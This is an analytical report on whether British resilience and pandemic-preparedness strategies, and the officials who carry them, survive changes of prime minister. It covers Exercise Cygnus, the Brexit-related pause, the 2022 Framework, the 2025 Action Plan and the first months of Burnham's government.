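# Keeping national resilience strategies and their senior officials in place when governments change

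## What is a national resilience strategy, and who carries it when governments change?

A national resilience strategy is a government's published plan for preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from all kinds of serious emergencies. Much of the plan covers floods, storms and heatwaves, because they happen most years. Extreme risks, which have a low or uncertain probability but would cause national or global harm, are harder to plan for. The usual example is a severe pandemic. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee added a solar storm that disables power supplies, satellite navigation and the internet for weeks, an attack on critical infrastructure, and the use of an engineered pathogen as a weapon. The committee also took evidence on artificial intelligence.

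Resilience here means the capacity to absorb and recover from any kind of shock. The Lords committee concluded that the state should build general preparedness instead of trying to forecast and mitigate risks one at a time. Covid-19 had just exposed the limits of forecasting. British governments had ranked a pandemic among their highest-priority security risks for a decade, yet a public register of 2017 had projected only 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. The committee's conclusion slightly overstates the choice, because some risks need their own preparations, such as a stock of antiviral drugs for a pandemic. The government has kept both approaches, with an "all hazards" plan and separate strategies (some finished, some promised) for biological threats, pandemics, energy, transport and cyber attacks.

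### Why preparation takes longer than a government lasts

Resilience work is slow, mostly for practical reasons. Someone has to buy a stockpile, store it and replace it as it expires. Infrastructure takes even longer. Britain has not built a reservoir since 1992, according to The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026), and a prime minister who ordered one today would probably leave office before it was filled.

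Exercises take time too, because a rehearsal is worth little until somebody acts on what went wrong. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries, reported on the first year of the current strategy in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). It described Exercise PEGASUS as the largest pandemic rehearsal in British history. The early findings fed into a pandemic strategy of March 2026 that runs to 2030, but the full report was not due until the following winter. It also takes time to train enough people. The Cabinet Office has put more than 4,500 civil servants through a crisis management course since 2023, and some of that training is wasted whenever one of them moves to unrelated work.

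Britain's Biological Security Strategy shows how a resilience strategy can outlast the leaders responsible for it. It was published in 2023, has commitments due by 2028 and aims to make the country resilient to biological risks by 2030. By the end of 2026, three prime ministers had been responsible for it, and a general election must be held before the 2030 target date.

### The British machinery

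The system starts from the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified account of the most serious risks to the country. The National Risk Register is the public version. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office announced seven new entries in the register, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure and on water supplies (*Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*). It described the register as a planning tool and warned against reading it as a prediction.

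Each risk has a lead government department, which is responsible for planning for it and responding to it. Officials there estimate how likely the event is within the next two to five years and how much harm it would do, and panels of outside experts review the estimates. With expert help, officials also write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the event, which planners use to decide what to have ready. Before Covid-19, the pandemic scenario was an influenza pandemic; the Cabinet Office now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread. It also measures 23 national response capabilities against the scenarios, and in 2026 it set up its first team to challenge its own findings.

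In 2021 the Lords committee thought this system far too secretive, poor at foreseeing how one failure causes others, and biased against unlikely but very harmful events. The Cabinet Office has since changed its methods and in December 2025 piloted a scheme for independent experts to check preparedness. So far the main account of the reforms' progress comes from the Cabinet Office.

Much of the practical work happens locally. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and other local responders to prepare for emergencies, and they plan together in local resilience forums. A change of prime minister doesn't remove these people from their jobs, which is one reason to expect local planning to be steadier than national planning. However, the forums depend on Whitehall for guidance and for much of their information about risks.

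The lead-department model is less secure. The Cabinet Office calls it "an established way of working", and a prime minister can reorganise departments quickly. Andy Burnham did so in July 2026, days after he succeeded Keir Starmer. He broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, moving telecoms to the culture ministry and moving AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (the state body that tests advanced AI systems) to the Cabinet Office. Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that, where possible, the changes took practical effect on the day they were announced.

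### The unit at the centre

Successive prime ministers have also changed the structure of the Cabinet Office, as the Institute for Government, a London research institute, points out in its guide to the department. Until 2022 a single unit, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, handled all the department's resilience work. That August, as the Emergency Planning College recorded, ministers announced that it would be split into a COBR Unit for acute emergencies and a second unit for longer-term work, which became the Resilience Directorate. (COBR stands for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials meet to run the response to a national emergency.) In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged the two units into the COBR Directorate.

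There is a case for either arrangement. A separate unit gives long-term work some protection from immediate crises, which the Lords committee had complained absorbed much of the government's time and resources. A merged unit makes one person responsible for both preparation and response. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, gave the second reason in a parliamentary answer of January 2026, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces under the title *Emergencies* (2026). He added that the department wanted a smaller and more strategic centre. He had been asked who was now responsible for implementing the Resilience Action Plan, which was six months old. Jarvis replied that the new directorate was responsible for coordinating resilience, planning and crisis management, but did not mention the plan by name. An earlier answer on Parallel Parliament was more explicit, stating that the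 old Resilience Directorate "owns and drives implementation" of the strategy of the time.

It is less clear whether the directorate moved again in July 2026. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet to house No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and cabinet. The Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* lists the functions that were leaving for other ministries, including equality policy, public sector fraud and investment security. Resilience is not on the list, so the directorate appears to have stayed within the Cabinet Office family, but the fact sheet does not show whether it joined the new office.

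Government Communications placed the old Resilience Directorate in the Economic and Domestic Secretariat. The Cabinet Office noted in *Juliet Chua appointed as the Interim Permanent Secretary* (2026) that this secretariat belonged to the new office by December 2026. This is only a partial clue, because the other half of the merged unit came from the National Security Secretariat.

### Who leaves and who stays

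In this report, a transition is a change of governing party, or a change of head of government while the same party stays in power. Burnham's arrival was a change of head of government only. If a prime minister moves only the responsible minister, we call it a reshuffle.

In Britain, officials usually stay in their posts when the government and its ministers change, because civil servants are permanent employees of the state who work for whichever government is in power. In July 2026, all eight Cabinet Office ministers were new to their posts, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*, though Jarvis was returning to a department he had left only in June. The top officials mostly carried on. Markson (2026), in *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency*, reported that Cat Little would remain the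 Cabinet Office's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, and that Dan York-Smith would keep running the prime minister's private office.

However, a permanent civil service career doesn't guarantee that an official will stay in a particular post. Sir Chris Wormald became cabinet secretary, the UK's most senior civil servant, in December 2024. He left in February 2026, under the same prime minister who had appointed him, after the shortest tenure in the office's history. *Chris Wormald steps down as cabinet secretary* (Markson, 2026) quotes the official statement, which described a mutual agreement and gave no reason.

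A transition can also move officials without removing anyone from the service. Clive Maxwell had been second permanent secretary at the energy department and its predecessor since 2022, with one short break. The July reorganisation moved him from the ministry that plans for long power failures to head an agency for recruitment, pensions and government cars. Little was still at the Cabinet Office in late July, but Chua replaces her as interim permanent secretary on 1 January 2027, so a count of senior officials who stayed through the transition would include her in July but not in January.

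In a system of political appointees, the head of government also chooses the people who run departments and agencies, and they normally leave with the leader who chose them. The United States is the usual example. The president appoints the national cyber director, who oversees federal cybersecurity policy, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Sean Cairncross took the post in August 2025 and had left by November 2026, after a run of serious technology outages. The Free Press Journal, in *Who is Kirsten Davies, The New US National Cyber Chief?*, found conflicting accounts of whether the White House had fired him. His successor, Davies, came from a Pentagon post she had held for less than a year, and could serve only in an acting capacity until the Senate confirmed someone.

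Cairncross left after about fifteen months, although Donald Trump was president throughout. Wormald, the permanent official, left after about fourteen. Two cases are too few to establish typical turnover rates, but they show that the formal difference between the systems, whether the top official must leave with the leader, does not determine how long an official stays. An appointee can help a strategy through a personal link to the president, whose support it needs. A career official is more likely to supply institutional memory, meaning what an organisation still knows, through its people and records, about past decisions and the reasons for them.

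### The senior resilience posts

Three kinds of post matter most in Britain.

- **The responsible minister.** Louise Haigh has headed the Cabinet Office in cabinet since July 2026. Jarvis, now Security Minister, presented the government's advice to households that October. The job has wandered between titles: Kit Malthouse was Minister for Resilience in the summer of 2022, and Darren Jones, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, gave the annual resilience statement to Parliament in July 2026.
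- **The head of the central unit.** This is the director of the COBR Directorate. A director stands on the second rung of the senior civil service, which runs from deputy director to permanent secretary, so the official who holds the system together is two grades below the top of the department.
- **The departmental leads.** These are the officials in each lead government department who plan for its risks, and the permanent secretaries above them.

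The middle post is easy to underrate. In a witness statement to the Covid-19 inquiry about the years before the pandemic (Cabinet Office, 2023), the permanent secretary described the department's general role and left the detailed questions to Roger Hargreaves, then director of the COBR Unit. The Cabinet Office had also promised in December 2022, in *Government to strengthen national resilience*, to appoint a Head of Resilience to set guidance and encourage departments to meet standards.

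### Political backing, money and people

A strategy can lose any one of these while keeping the other two.

The October 2026 advice to households is a small example of backing. In mid-July the Cabinet Office promised a public campaign on preparing for emergencies "later this year". Burnham became prime minister within days. The National, citing Bloomberg, reported that Starmer had planned an earlier launch and that Burnham delayed it because he feared a gloomy start to his premiership. The advice came out on 22 October and told people to keep three days of water and food. This delay barely counts as a stall, if a stall is a commitment that a government pauses, drops, delays past its date or announces again as new. The pause lasted months at most, and the government met its published deadline. The claim about Burnham's motive also comes from a single press report.

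Funding can fall short even when ministers support the strategy. The Lords committee noted that prevention costs far less than response, but that governments have little incentive to spend money preparing for events that may never happen, especially unlikely ones. Funding can also expire regardless of who is in office. For instance, up to £2.5 million for voluntary groups that help in emergencies ends in March 2029.

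Losing people is harder to see from outside than losing the commitment or the budget. The commitment can still be on the website and the budget line intact while a new director works out why a predecessor chose a particular stockpile or deadline. A missed target can look the same whichever of the three is lost, but each loss needs a different remedy. Keeping the director of the COBR Directorate in post for five years would not have brought the household campaign forward if, as Bloomberg reported, it was the prime minister who hesitated.

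## What happened to Britain's pandemic preparations before Covid-19?

Britain's pandemic preparations are a good test of whether changes of government stall a strategy, because a public inquiry has examined them in detail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Baroness Hallett, can compel ministers and officials to produce documents and testify on oath. It obtained more than 200 witness statements about the years before the pandemic. In *Module 1*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its governments had left much of the preparation unfinished.

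Theresa May succeeded David Cameron as prime minister in July 2016, and Boris Johnson succeeded her in July 2019. All three were Conservatives, so a change of party cannot explain what happened to the preparations.

### The 2011 strategy

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after an independent review of the response to swine flu in 2009–10. Labour was in power when swine flu arrived, and Cameron's Conservative-led coalition drew on that experience when it wrote the strategy.

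Planners assumed that half the population might have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In the UK's 2020 population, that would mean up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Hallett's main criticism is that planners thought too little about how to prevent deaths on this scale. They had also meant the strategy to be adaptable to other diseases, but the government virtually abandoned it when it first faced Covid-19.

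Nobody updated the strategy in the meantime. Ministerial turnover doesn't explain this well, because Jeremy Hunt was health secretary from September 2012 to July 2018 and stayed in the post when the prime minister changed in 2016. In March 2018, when the strategy was more than six years old, the government listed a refresh of it among its tasks for the next 12 months.

### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England, the agency then responsible for controlling infectious diseases, led a national rehearsal called Exercise Cygnus on 18–20 October 2016, three months after May took office. According to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part from the devolved administrations, 13 Whitehall departments, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons.

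Participants in Exercise Cygnus tested the 2011 strategy and its supporting plans against a severe influenza pandemic. The UK government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* acknowledges that the organisers did not design the exercise to cover other diseases or to find ways of preventing widespread transmission. Even within those limits, the conclusion was that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as quoted by Peters in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*.

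In February 2017 May chaired a ministerial meeting on pandemic influenza, which set up a programme to deal with the findings. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, jointly chaired by officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department, ran the programme (Hargreaves, 2023, *Third Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*). The board had five strands of work, which it aimed to finish by the first quarter of 2018: health care, adult social care, managing a large number of deaths, staff absence in critical industries, and emergency legislation and communications.

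By March 2018 officials had improved the health sector's plans for expanding beyond normal capacity and agreed the British government's measures for a draft pandemic bill, to be held in reserve until needed. But they still had to write guidance for health and care services, test the plans in exercises and replace the 2011 strategy.

The best count of completed work comes from a tracker that officials compiled in June 2020. The Cabinet Office found that the government had fully addressed 8 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, partly addressed 6 and was still working on the other 8. The commonly quoted figure of 8 out of 22 is therefore correct for June, but not necessarily for January, when Covid-19 reached Britain. The January figure was probably no higher, because some of the work could have been completed during the response. Scotland did better, with 8 of the 22 recommendations still incomplete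 when the pandemic struck, including the expansion of social care capacity and the fit-testing of protective equipment.

This was hard for anyone outside government to check at the time. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, reportedly said in May 2020 that officials had assured him that every recommendation had been implemented. Lord Harries of Pentregarth challenged this in a House of Lords exchange recorded in Hansard's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020), citing the head of a care providers' association who said that clear recommendations had not been implemented. Hancock (2020) published the exercise report that October, four years to the day after the exercise ended. Councils had not been informed either, according to evidence to the Inquiry that Peters reported, although eight local resilience forums had taken part in the exercise.

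### Operation Yellowhammer

Operation Yellowhammer was the government's contingency planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. It needed people who knew how to plan for shortages and disruption, and many of them worked on resilience.

At the readiness board's meeting in November 2018, Katharine Hammond, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, reported a large increase in no-deal planning. According to the minutes, the chair reminded the board that prioritising this work should not mean deprioritising everything else. The board did not meet again for a year. After the cabinet agreed in December to prioritise no-deal preparations, the secretariat continued a few essential activities and paused the rest. Work continued on the draft pandemic bill and on plans for managing excess deaths, but departments moved staff elsewhere and the refresh of the 2011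 strategy did not happen.

The pause also delayed work in Wales and Northern Ireland. Welsh officials seem to have decided to wait for the British government to update the 2011 strategy, which it never did. Officials in Northern Ireland stopped updating guidance on how health and social care would cope with a surge of patients, and had not resumed when Covid-19 arrived.

However, the programme was already about eight months past its original target when the board stopped meeting, so Yellowhammer can't have caused the whole delay. Hallett judged that the work would not have been finished on time even without Yellowhammer.

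Several ministers defended the Brexit work. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that the work had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could redeploy to the Covid-19 response. Michael Gove agreed. Other evidence pointed to larger stockpiles of critical medicines, a better understanding of supply chains and closer relationships with industry.

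Hallett recorded these benefits without disputing them, but replied that the system depended on stopping preparations for one emergency to prepare for another, which left it under constant strain. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether Yellowhammer did more good or harm. The gains were in staff and supplies, which are useful in almost any crisis, while the losses were mostly in specific plans, such as those for social care. Nobody can say how much better the response would have been with the plans finished but without the extra staff.

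Cygnus was an influenza exercise, so completing all 22 lessons would not by itself have given Britain a mass testing system or a plan for controlling its borders. More capacity in social care would have helped against any respiratory disease. A new edition of the strategy would have helped only if it had covered more than influenza, and it might not have.

### The ministerial sub-committee

Cameron created the National Security Council, a cabinet committee, soon after he took office in 2010. It concentrated on malicious threats such as terrorism. A sub-committee on Threats, Hazards, Resilience and Contingencies covered emergency planning, including for natural hazards such as pandemics. Cameron chaired the sub-committee, and his policy minister, Oliver Letwin, chaired it when he was absent. Both men told the Inquiry that ministers this senior were needed to get things done, though they had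 some interest in thinking so because the arrangements were their own.

Letwin left the government with Cameron in July 2016. According to Hallett, the sub-committee last met on 21 February 2017, when May chaired the meeting that launched the Cygnus programme. But Hargreaves said it met repeatedly from July 2018 to discuss leaving the European Union. Both accounts can be right if February 2017 was the last time it met on ordinary resilience business, though neither Hallett nor Hargreaves says so. Both agree that the sub-committee did not meet in 2019, when a committee on preparing for Brexit took over its role.

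Johnson became prime minister on 24 July 2019. Two days later the cabinet secretary, Sir Mark Sedwill, sent him a proposal for fewer committees, designed around the new government's focus on Brexit. Three would deal with Brexit and three with everything else, and all other committees would stop meeting. Johnson essentially accepted the proposal, and on 29 July the government announced the new structure, which did not include the resilience sub-committee. Hammond told the Inquiry that ministers could have reconvened the sub-committee if needed, but accepted that they had in effect abolished it.

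The government later said, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that this was an administrative consolidation and that the full National Security Council had taken over resilience. But Hallett found that no group of ministers was overseeing the sub-committee's former business across government immediately before the pandemic. A witness similarly complained, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that politicians no longer had a forum to discuss non-malicious risks.

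It is harder to show that the abolition did any damage. Hargreaves wrote that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision on pandemic preparedness that was delayed or missed as a result. He conceded that the new arrangements had not really been tested, because much of the work was paused in the second half of 2019. But Sedwill wanted the sub-committee back, and on 14 February 2020 he advised Johnson to restore it with the home secretary in the chair. He had waited until after the December 2019 election and the reshuffle that followed, by which time Covid-19 was already spreading. Ministers did not act on his advice before the pandemic struck. The Cabinet Office later accepted a recommendation to re-establish the sub-committee or an equivalent, and reported that a new one was already in place.

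### Transition or competing work?

The table sets the main interruptions in Hallett's and Hargreaves's accounts beside the changes of leader.

| Body | Interruption | Nearest change of leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial sub-committee | No recorded pandemic meeting after February 2017; abolished July 2019 | Last pandemic meeting seven months after May took office; abolished within a week of Johnson's arrival |
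| Health department's influenza board | No meeting between October 2018 and December 2020 | Gap began almost ten months before Johnson's arrival |
| Pandemic Flu Readiness Board | No meeting between November 2018 and November 2019 | Gap began eight months before Johnson's arrival and ended four months after it |
| Scottish Pandemic Flu Preparedness Board | No meeting between November 2018 and June 2019 | None in Scotland |

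Only the abolition of the sub-committee followed directly from a transition. The 2016 transition may have weakened ministerial interest in resilience, since Letwin left and the sub-committee apparently never discussed pandemics again after the February meeting. But May's government started the most ambitious programme of pandemic work in years. The 2019 transition came too late to have caused the main pause. The readiness board resumed meeting under Johnson, after the October Brexit deadline had passed, and it did so without the sub-committee.

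Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister throughout, but the Scottish board still cancelled or postponed meetings from the same month as the British one, because officials were unavailable, Yellowhammer took priority, or both. This is good evidence that a strategy can stall without a change of leader if the people working on it are needed for more urgent work.

Turnover among the most senior officials doesn't explain the pause either. Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from August 2016 to August 2020. Sir Chris Wormald, who later became cabinet secretary, became permanent secretary at the health department in May 2016 and was still there when Covid-19 arrived. Gillian Russell, the Scottish director who gave evidence about the cancelled meetings, had been in post since 2015. All three knew what Cygnus had found and what remained to be done.

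Hallett named a lack of institutional memory as one cause of inaction and linked it to frequent changes of personnel. Her evidence consists mostly of general remarks about churn among officials and a "revolving door" of ministers. She does not trace a particular unfinished lesson from Cygnus to someone's departure. Turnover lower down may have mattered, but the evidence is much stronger for two of her other causes, staff shortages and bureaucracy. The secretariat's standing response team was fairly small, and since 2009 the Cabinet Office had been directly involved in at least 32 emergencies that forced it to rearrange its priorities. Overlapping boards and long planning documents also took the place of practical capacity.

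Brexit and the transitions cannot be treated as separate causes, though. Cameron resigned because he lost the Brexit referendum, May resigned because she could not get her deal through Parliament, and Johnson reorganised the committees to deliver Brexit. The same political crisis led to two changes of prime minister and took the staff away. In a case like this, transitions and stalls would be correlated even if no transition had caused a stall.

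### Nobody had to continue

The pause began because of competing work, and it could last so long because neither the readiness board nor the sub-committee could make departments finish their work. The board reported to the sub-committee, which received updates but had no formal process for checking them. Each department remained responsible for its own sector, and the Cabinet Office did not formally assess whether departments or local bodies were ready.

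As a result, officials could miss a deadline without explaining themselves to anyone outside the system. The board's progress report for March 2019 never went to the sub-committee. In November 2019 officials proposed to send one the following March, assuming ministers would have re-formed the sub-committee by then. The health department's own influenza board, which usually met twice a year, went more than two years without a meeting. Hargreaves cited the dates of its meetings as a reason to doubt that abolishing the sub-committee had affected it. The dates also suggest that making one department responsible for a risk did not guarantee that its officials would keep working on it.

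Hallett wanted to replace this informality with fixed dates and publication. At least every three years, governments would reassess their strategy for the largest emergencies and report to their legislatures on preparedness. They would publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six. She also wanted to abolish the lead-department model for such emergencies and create an independent statutory body, which she called her most important recommendation. In its formal response, the UK government (2025) accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. But Markson (2025) noted in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had avoided committing to the new body.

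Fixed dates would have made the 2019 pause much harder to hide, but they would not have provided anyone to do the work. In 2017, well before Yellowhammer, Cabinet Office officials proposed a team to help local forums check and improve their emergency plans. The government's security review of March 2018 did not include the proposal, and Hargreaves understood that this was because ministers and officials had not given it priority for resources.

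## How has Britain's resilience strategy fared across changes of government since 2021?

Britain has had four changes of prime minister since it began work on a national resilience strategy in July 2021. Liz Truss succeeded Boris Johnson in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak succeeded her seven weeks later. Keir Starmer took office after Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Andy Burnham succeeded him on 20 July 2026. Over the same five years the government published one strategy, replaced it with another, and reported on the first year of each.

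Most of the commitments survived, but their names, dates and sometimes their size tended to change. A change of government can't explain the longest delay against a published deadline, because that deadline passed in the middle of Starmer's time in office.

### The Conservative framework, 2021–23

Johnson's government opened a call for evidence in July 2021, and Sunak's government published the result, the UK Government Resilience Framework, 17 months later, in December 2022. The two changes of prime minister in 2022 may have slowed the work, but officials were also busy with related work that year. The sources that the Cabinet Office later listed for its 2025 plan include a review of the government's crisis capabilities, a review of the Civil Contingencies Act and a reply to the House of Lords committee, all from 2022.

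The Framework had three principles: a shared understanding of risks, prevention rather than cure, and the involvement of the whole of society. A year later the UK Government (2023) reported a good deal of progress. It had published a much more open National Risk Register, started an emergency alert service for mobile phones, set up a ministerial sub-committee on resilience and appointed a Head of Resilience. It had also run two national exercises, on a power failure and a terrorist attack. On 4 December 2023 Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, gave Parliament the first annual statement on risk and resilience. This is the government's own account, but it is fairly easy to check whether things like a register or an alert service exist.

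Claims about whether a reorganisation worked deserve more suspicion. In the same update, ministers said that splitting the Cabinet Office's resilience staff into two units in 2022 had created "more stability and capacity for both tasks". After merging the units in 2025, the Cabinet Office said the change supported "a pivot to practical delivery". Both statements could be true, but they are the department's descriptions of its own decisions.

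### The review after the 2024 election

Starmer's government reviewed resilience in its first year and published the Resilience Action Plan on 8 July 2025. The change of party was only one reason for the new plan. Hallett's first report appeared two weeks after the election, and the final report on the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, followed that September. The Cabinet Office described the review as a response to both inquiries. A re-elected Conservative government would also have had to respond to them, though it might have kept the strategy's title.

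The reviewers kept more of the earlier strategy than they dropped. They aimed to retain what had succeeded, and examined the Conservatives' reports and the commitments still outstanding under the Framework. The "whole of society" principle became one of the new plan's three objectives, alongside continuing to assess the country's resilience and strengthening the public sector's own system. "Prevention rather than cure" was no longer a top-level principle.

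Practical work continued during the review. The Cabinet Office updated the National Risk Register in January 2025 and the Amber Book, its crisis management manual, in April. A training academy and five local pilot schemes also started that month. The crisis management course for civil servants, which had trained 245 people by December 2023, kept growing after the election, and Labour set a target of training more than 9,000 over the Parliament.

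The Conservatives had promised two publications for 2024 that did not come out until July 2025: the results of their first public survey on preparedness, and more detail on "chronic" risks, meaning slow-moving problems such as antimicrobial resistance. The survey's fieldwork also took place in 2025, so the delay was not only in publishing the results. The election is a plausible cause of both delays, but the government gave no reason for either.

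Labour treated the Biological Security Strategy differently, keeping the Conservatives' 2023 document and its name. The strategy committed the lead minister to report to Parliament every year. Pat McFadden, the new minister, gave his first report in October 2024, three months after he took office (UK Government, 2025). By July 2026 the Cabinet Office was claiming progress on all 15 of the strategy's intended outcomes.

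The duty to report does not by itself explain why the biosecurity strategy survived, since the general Framework also came with an annual statement and Labour still replaced it. The biosecurity strategy may have been easier to inherit because it was only a year old and covered one group of related risks.

### Eight ministers in five years

The cabinet minister responsible for resilience has usually been the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title now normally given to a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. The table lists the people who have held that post or its equivalent since the call for evidence. Junior ministers often handled the daily work.

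| Minister | In post | Main event for the strategy | How the post changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Gove | July 2019 – September 2021 | Call for evidence | Reshuffle |
| Steve Barclay | September 2021 – July 2022 | Lords committee's report and the government's reply | Reshuffle |
| Kit Malthouse | July – September 2022 | Decision to split the central unit | Transition to Truss |
| Nadhim Zahawi | September – October 2022 | The split takes effect | Transition to Sunak |
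| Oliver Dowden | October 2022 – July 2024 | Framework; first annual statement | Transition to Starmer |
| Pat McFadden | July 2024 – September 2025 | Review; Resilience Action Plan | Reshuffle |
| Darren Jones | September 2025 – July 2026 | First report on the Action Plan | Transition to Burnham |
| Louise Haigh | Since July 2026 | Household campaign | – |

Four of the seven handovers came with a transition and three with a reshuffle. The six ministers from Barclay to Jones averaged just under ten months in the post. In 2022 it changed hands three times in under four months.

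Governments kept publishing resilience strategies despite the turnover of ministers. Dowden had been in post for less than two months when the Framework came out, so officials must have done most of the drafting under his predecessors. McFadden left two months after launching the Action Plan. Jones reported to Parliament on the plan's first year on 14 July 2026 and left the job within days. Only Dowden launched a strategy and stayed in post long enough to report on its first year.

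This record suggests that officials can keep a strategy document in place through rapid changes of minister. It provides less evidence about whether they can make other departments act on it. David Cameron and Oliver Letwin had told the Covid-19 inquiry that making departments act was the job of senior ministers, but when the minister changes every ten months, each one has little time to learn which departments are behind.

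### What became of particular promises

The next table tracks nine commitments through the Conservative update of December 2023, the two documents Labour published in July 2025, and the record since July 2026.

| Commitment | By December 2023 | July 2025 | Since July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Resilience Forum | Two meetings that year | Promise to "establish a strategic resilience forum" | "Inaugural meeting" due in autumn 2026 | Delayed, and announced again as new |
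| Chief resilience officers and local pilots | Eight pilot areas | Five pilots, to recruit officers | Recruitment to the last of five posts still under way | Kept, in fewer areas |
| Annual statement | First statement, 4 December | Statement on 8 July | Statement on 14 July | Kept, after a gap |
| Training academy | Due by 2025 | Open since April | Still running | Kept on time |
| 2030 horizon | Better-coordinated investment by 2030 | Objectives for "this Parliament" | Same objectives | Dropped from the general plan |
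| Public survey | Results due in 2024 | First results | Second results due in summer 2026 | Delayed |
| Ministerial sub-committee | In operation | Set up again after the election | No mention in the July report | Kept until at least July 2025 |
| Head of Resilience | In post | No mention | No mention | Unclear |
| Guidance for lead departments | Revised list of responsibilities | Fuller expectations due by the end of 2025 | Published on 26 November | Delayed |

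The Cabinet Office plans to launch a UK Resilience Forum, although a body of that name was already meeting in 2023. The 2023 forum brought together national and local government, infrastructure companies and charities such as the British Red Cross, and the UK Government reported that Dowden had chaired two meetings that year. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office promised to establish a "strategic resilience forum" for much the same people. A year later it called the promised body the UK Resilience Forum and said it would first meet in autumn 2026.

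The new forum has the same name as the old one, and its purpose and membership are similar enough that the two should be treated as related. The Cabinet Office could argue that the new forum has a narrower job, focused on carrying out the Action Plan's three objectives, but then neither of Labour's main documents explains why the old forum disappeared. The forum is best described as having stalled and then been revived under new terms.

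It is harder to establish why the forum lapsed. It could have met in early 2024 and lapsed at the election, or lapsed earlier. No report of the "inaugural" meeting is easy to find, so it may have happened without publicity or not at all.

The number of local pilot areas fell from eight on the Conservatives' list to five under Labour. Cumbria, Greater Manchester, London, Northumbria and Suffolk remained, while Gloucestershire, Thames Valley and West Mercia were no longer included. The government spent £2.55 million on the pilots in the first year and added £3.5 million for the second. Each area was to test stronger leadership of its local resilience forum, including by recruiting a chief resilience officer to a permanent senior post overseeing preparation across the area.

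The annual statement has fared better. Dowden gave the first in December 2023, and the next one in the government's documents is McFadden's in July 2025. That 19-month gap, which included the election, was too long for an annual statement. But McFadden continued a practice that his Conservative opponent had started, and Jones repeated it almost exactly a year later.

The UK Resilience Academy is the clearest success. Sunak's Conservative government had promised it by 2025, and Starmer's Labour government opened it in April of that year. The academy has a wider remit than the Emergency Planning College, which it replaced, with more online teaching and courses for businesses and charities. The change therefore goes beyond the name, although the academy occupies the college's North Yorkshire site. The Conservatives had always meant to build on the college.

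Labour's general resilience plan also drops the 2030 horizon, though less visibly. It sets objectives for "this Parliament", which must end by the summer of 2029. The Conservatives had wanted to coordinate government investment in resilience better by 2030. That aim partly survived, since officials developed a new way of examining departments' resilience spending for the 2025 Spending Review.

Changing the plan's end date by a year or so makes little practical difference. The bigger problem is that the plan now expires around a general election, so the next government will have a ready-made reason to order another review. The Biological Security Strategy and the new pandemic strategy still run to 2030.

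The post of Head of Resilience may have disappeared when the two central units merged, since it had belonged to one of them. Someone could be doing the same job under another title. The published documents don't show whether the government dropped the commitment or only stopped using the name.

### Burnham's first four months

On 14 July 2026, six days before Burnham took office, the Cabinet Office published its report on the Action Plan's first year. His arrival is an unusually clear test of whether the plan survives a change of government, because the list of outstanding promises was up to date when he took over.

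The delay to the household campaign, which Burnham reportedly held back as too gloomy a start, is the one most likely to have been caused by a change of government. The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026) reports that Bloomberg first revealed the delay in August, two months before the launch, so the story was not invented afterwards to explain a missed date.

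The launch on 22 October was deliberately quiet. Officials put the advice on a website, Security Minister Dan Jarvis sent Parliament a written statement, and no minister had interviews scheduled. According to The National, the news got out when journalists questioned the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, at the opening of a weapons factory. A week earlier, a representative of the British Retail Consortium had warned MPs that telling people to buy particular products could easily start panic buying. The risk of panic buying is a better reason for caution than the prime minister's image, and it would have applied under Starmer too.

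Continuity in the junior post does not seem to have protected the timetable. Jarvis was Security Minister in April, when he spoke about cyber defence in the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, and again at the launch. However, he was briefly away from the Cabinet Office and may have missed the last weeks of Starmer's planning. In any case, a prime minister who wants a cheerful first summer can overrule even a long-serving security minister.

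The harm was probably small, and October is arguably a better month than August for telling people to buy torches. The commitment was not scaled back either. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the launch was the first stage of a three-year campaign.

Other inherited work came out on schedule. Starmer's government had promised a transport resilience strategy in 2026, and the Department for Transport published one in November. Its three objectives, which the UK Resilience Academy's *The Department for Transport has published its Transport Resilience Strategy* summarises, follow those of the 2025 Action Plan closely. Departments were evidently still working to the previous prime minister's plan four months after he left. (The strategy also shows why official progress reports need careful reading.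 In the foreword to the July report, the Security Minister listed it among actions already taken. Further on, the Cabinet Office listed it among things still to do.)

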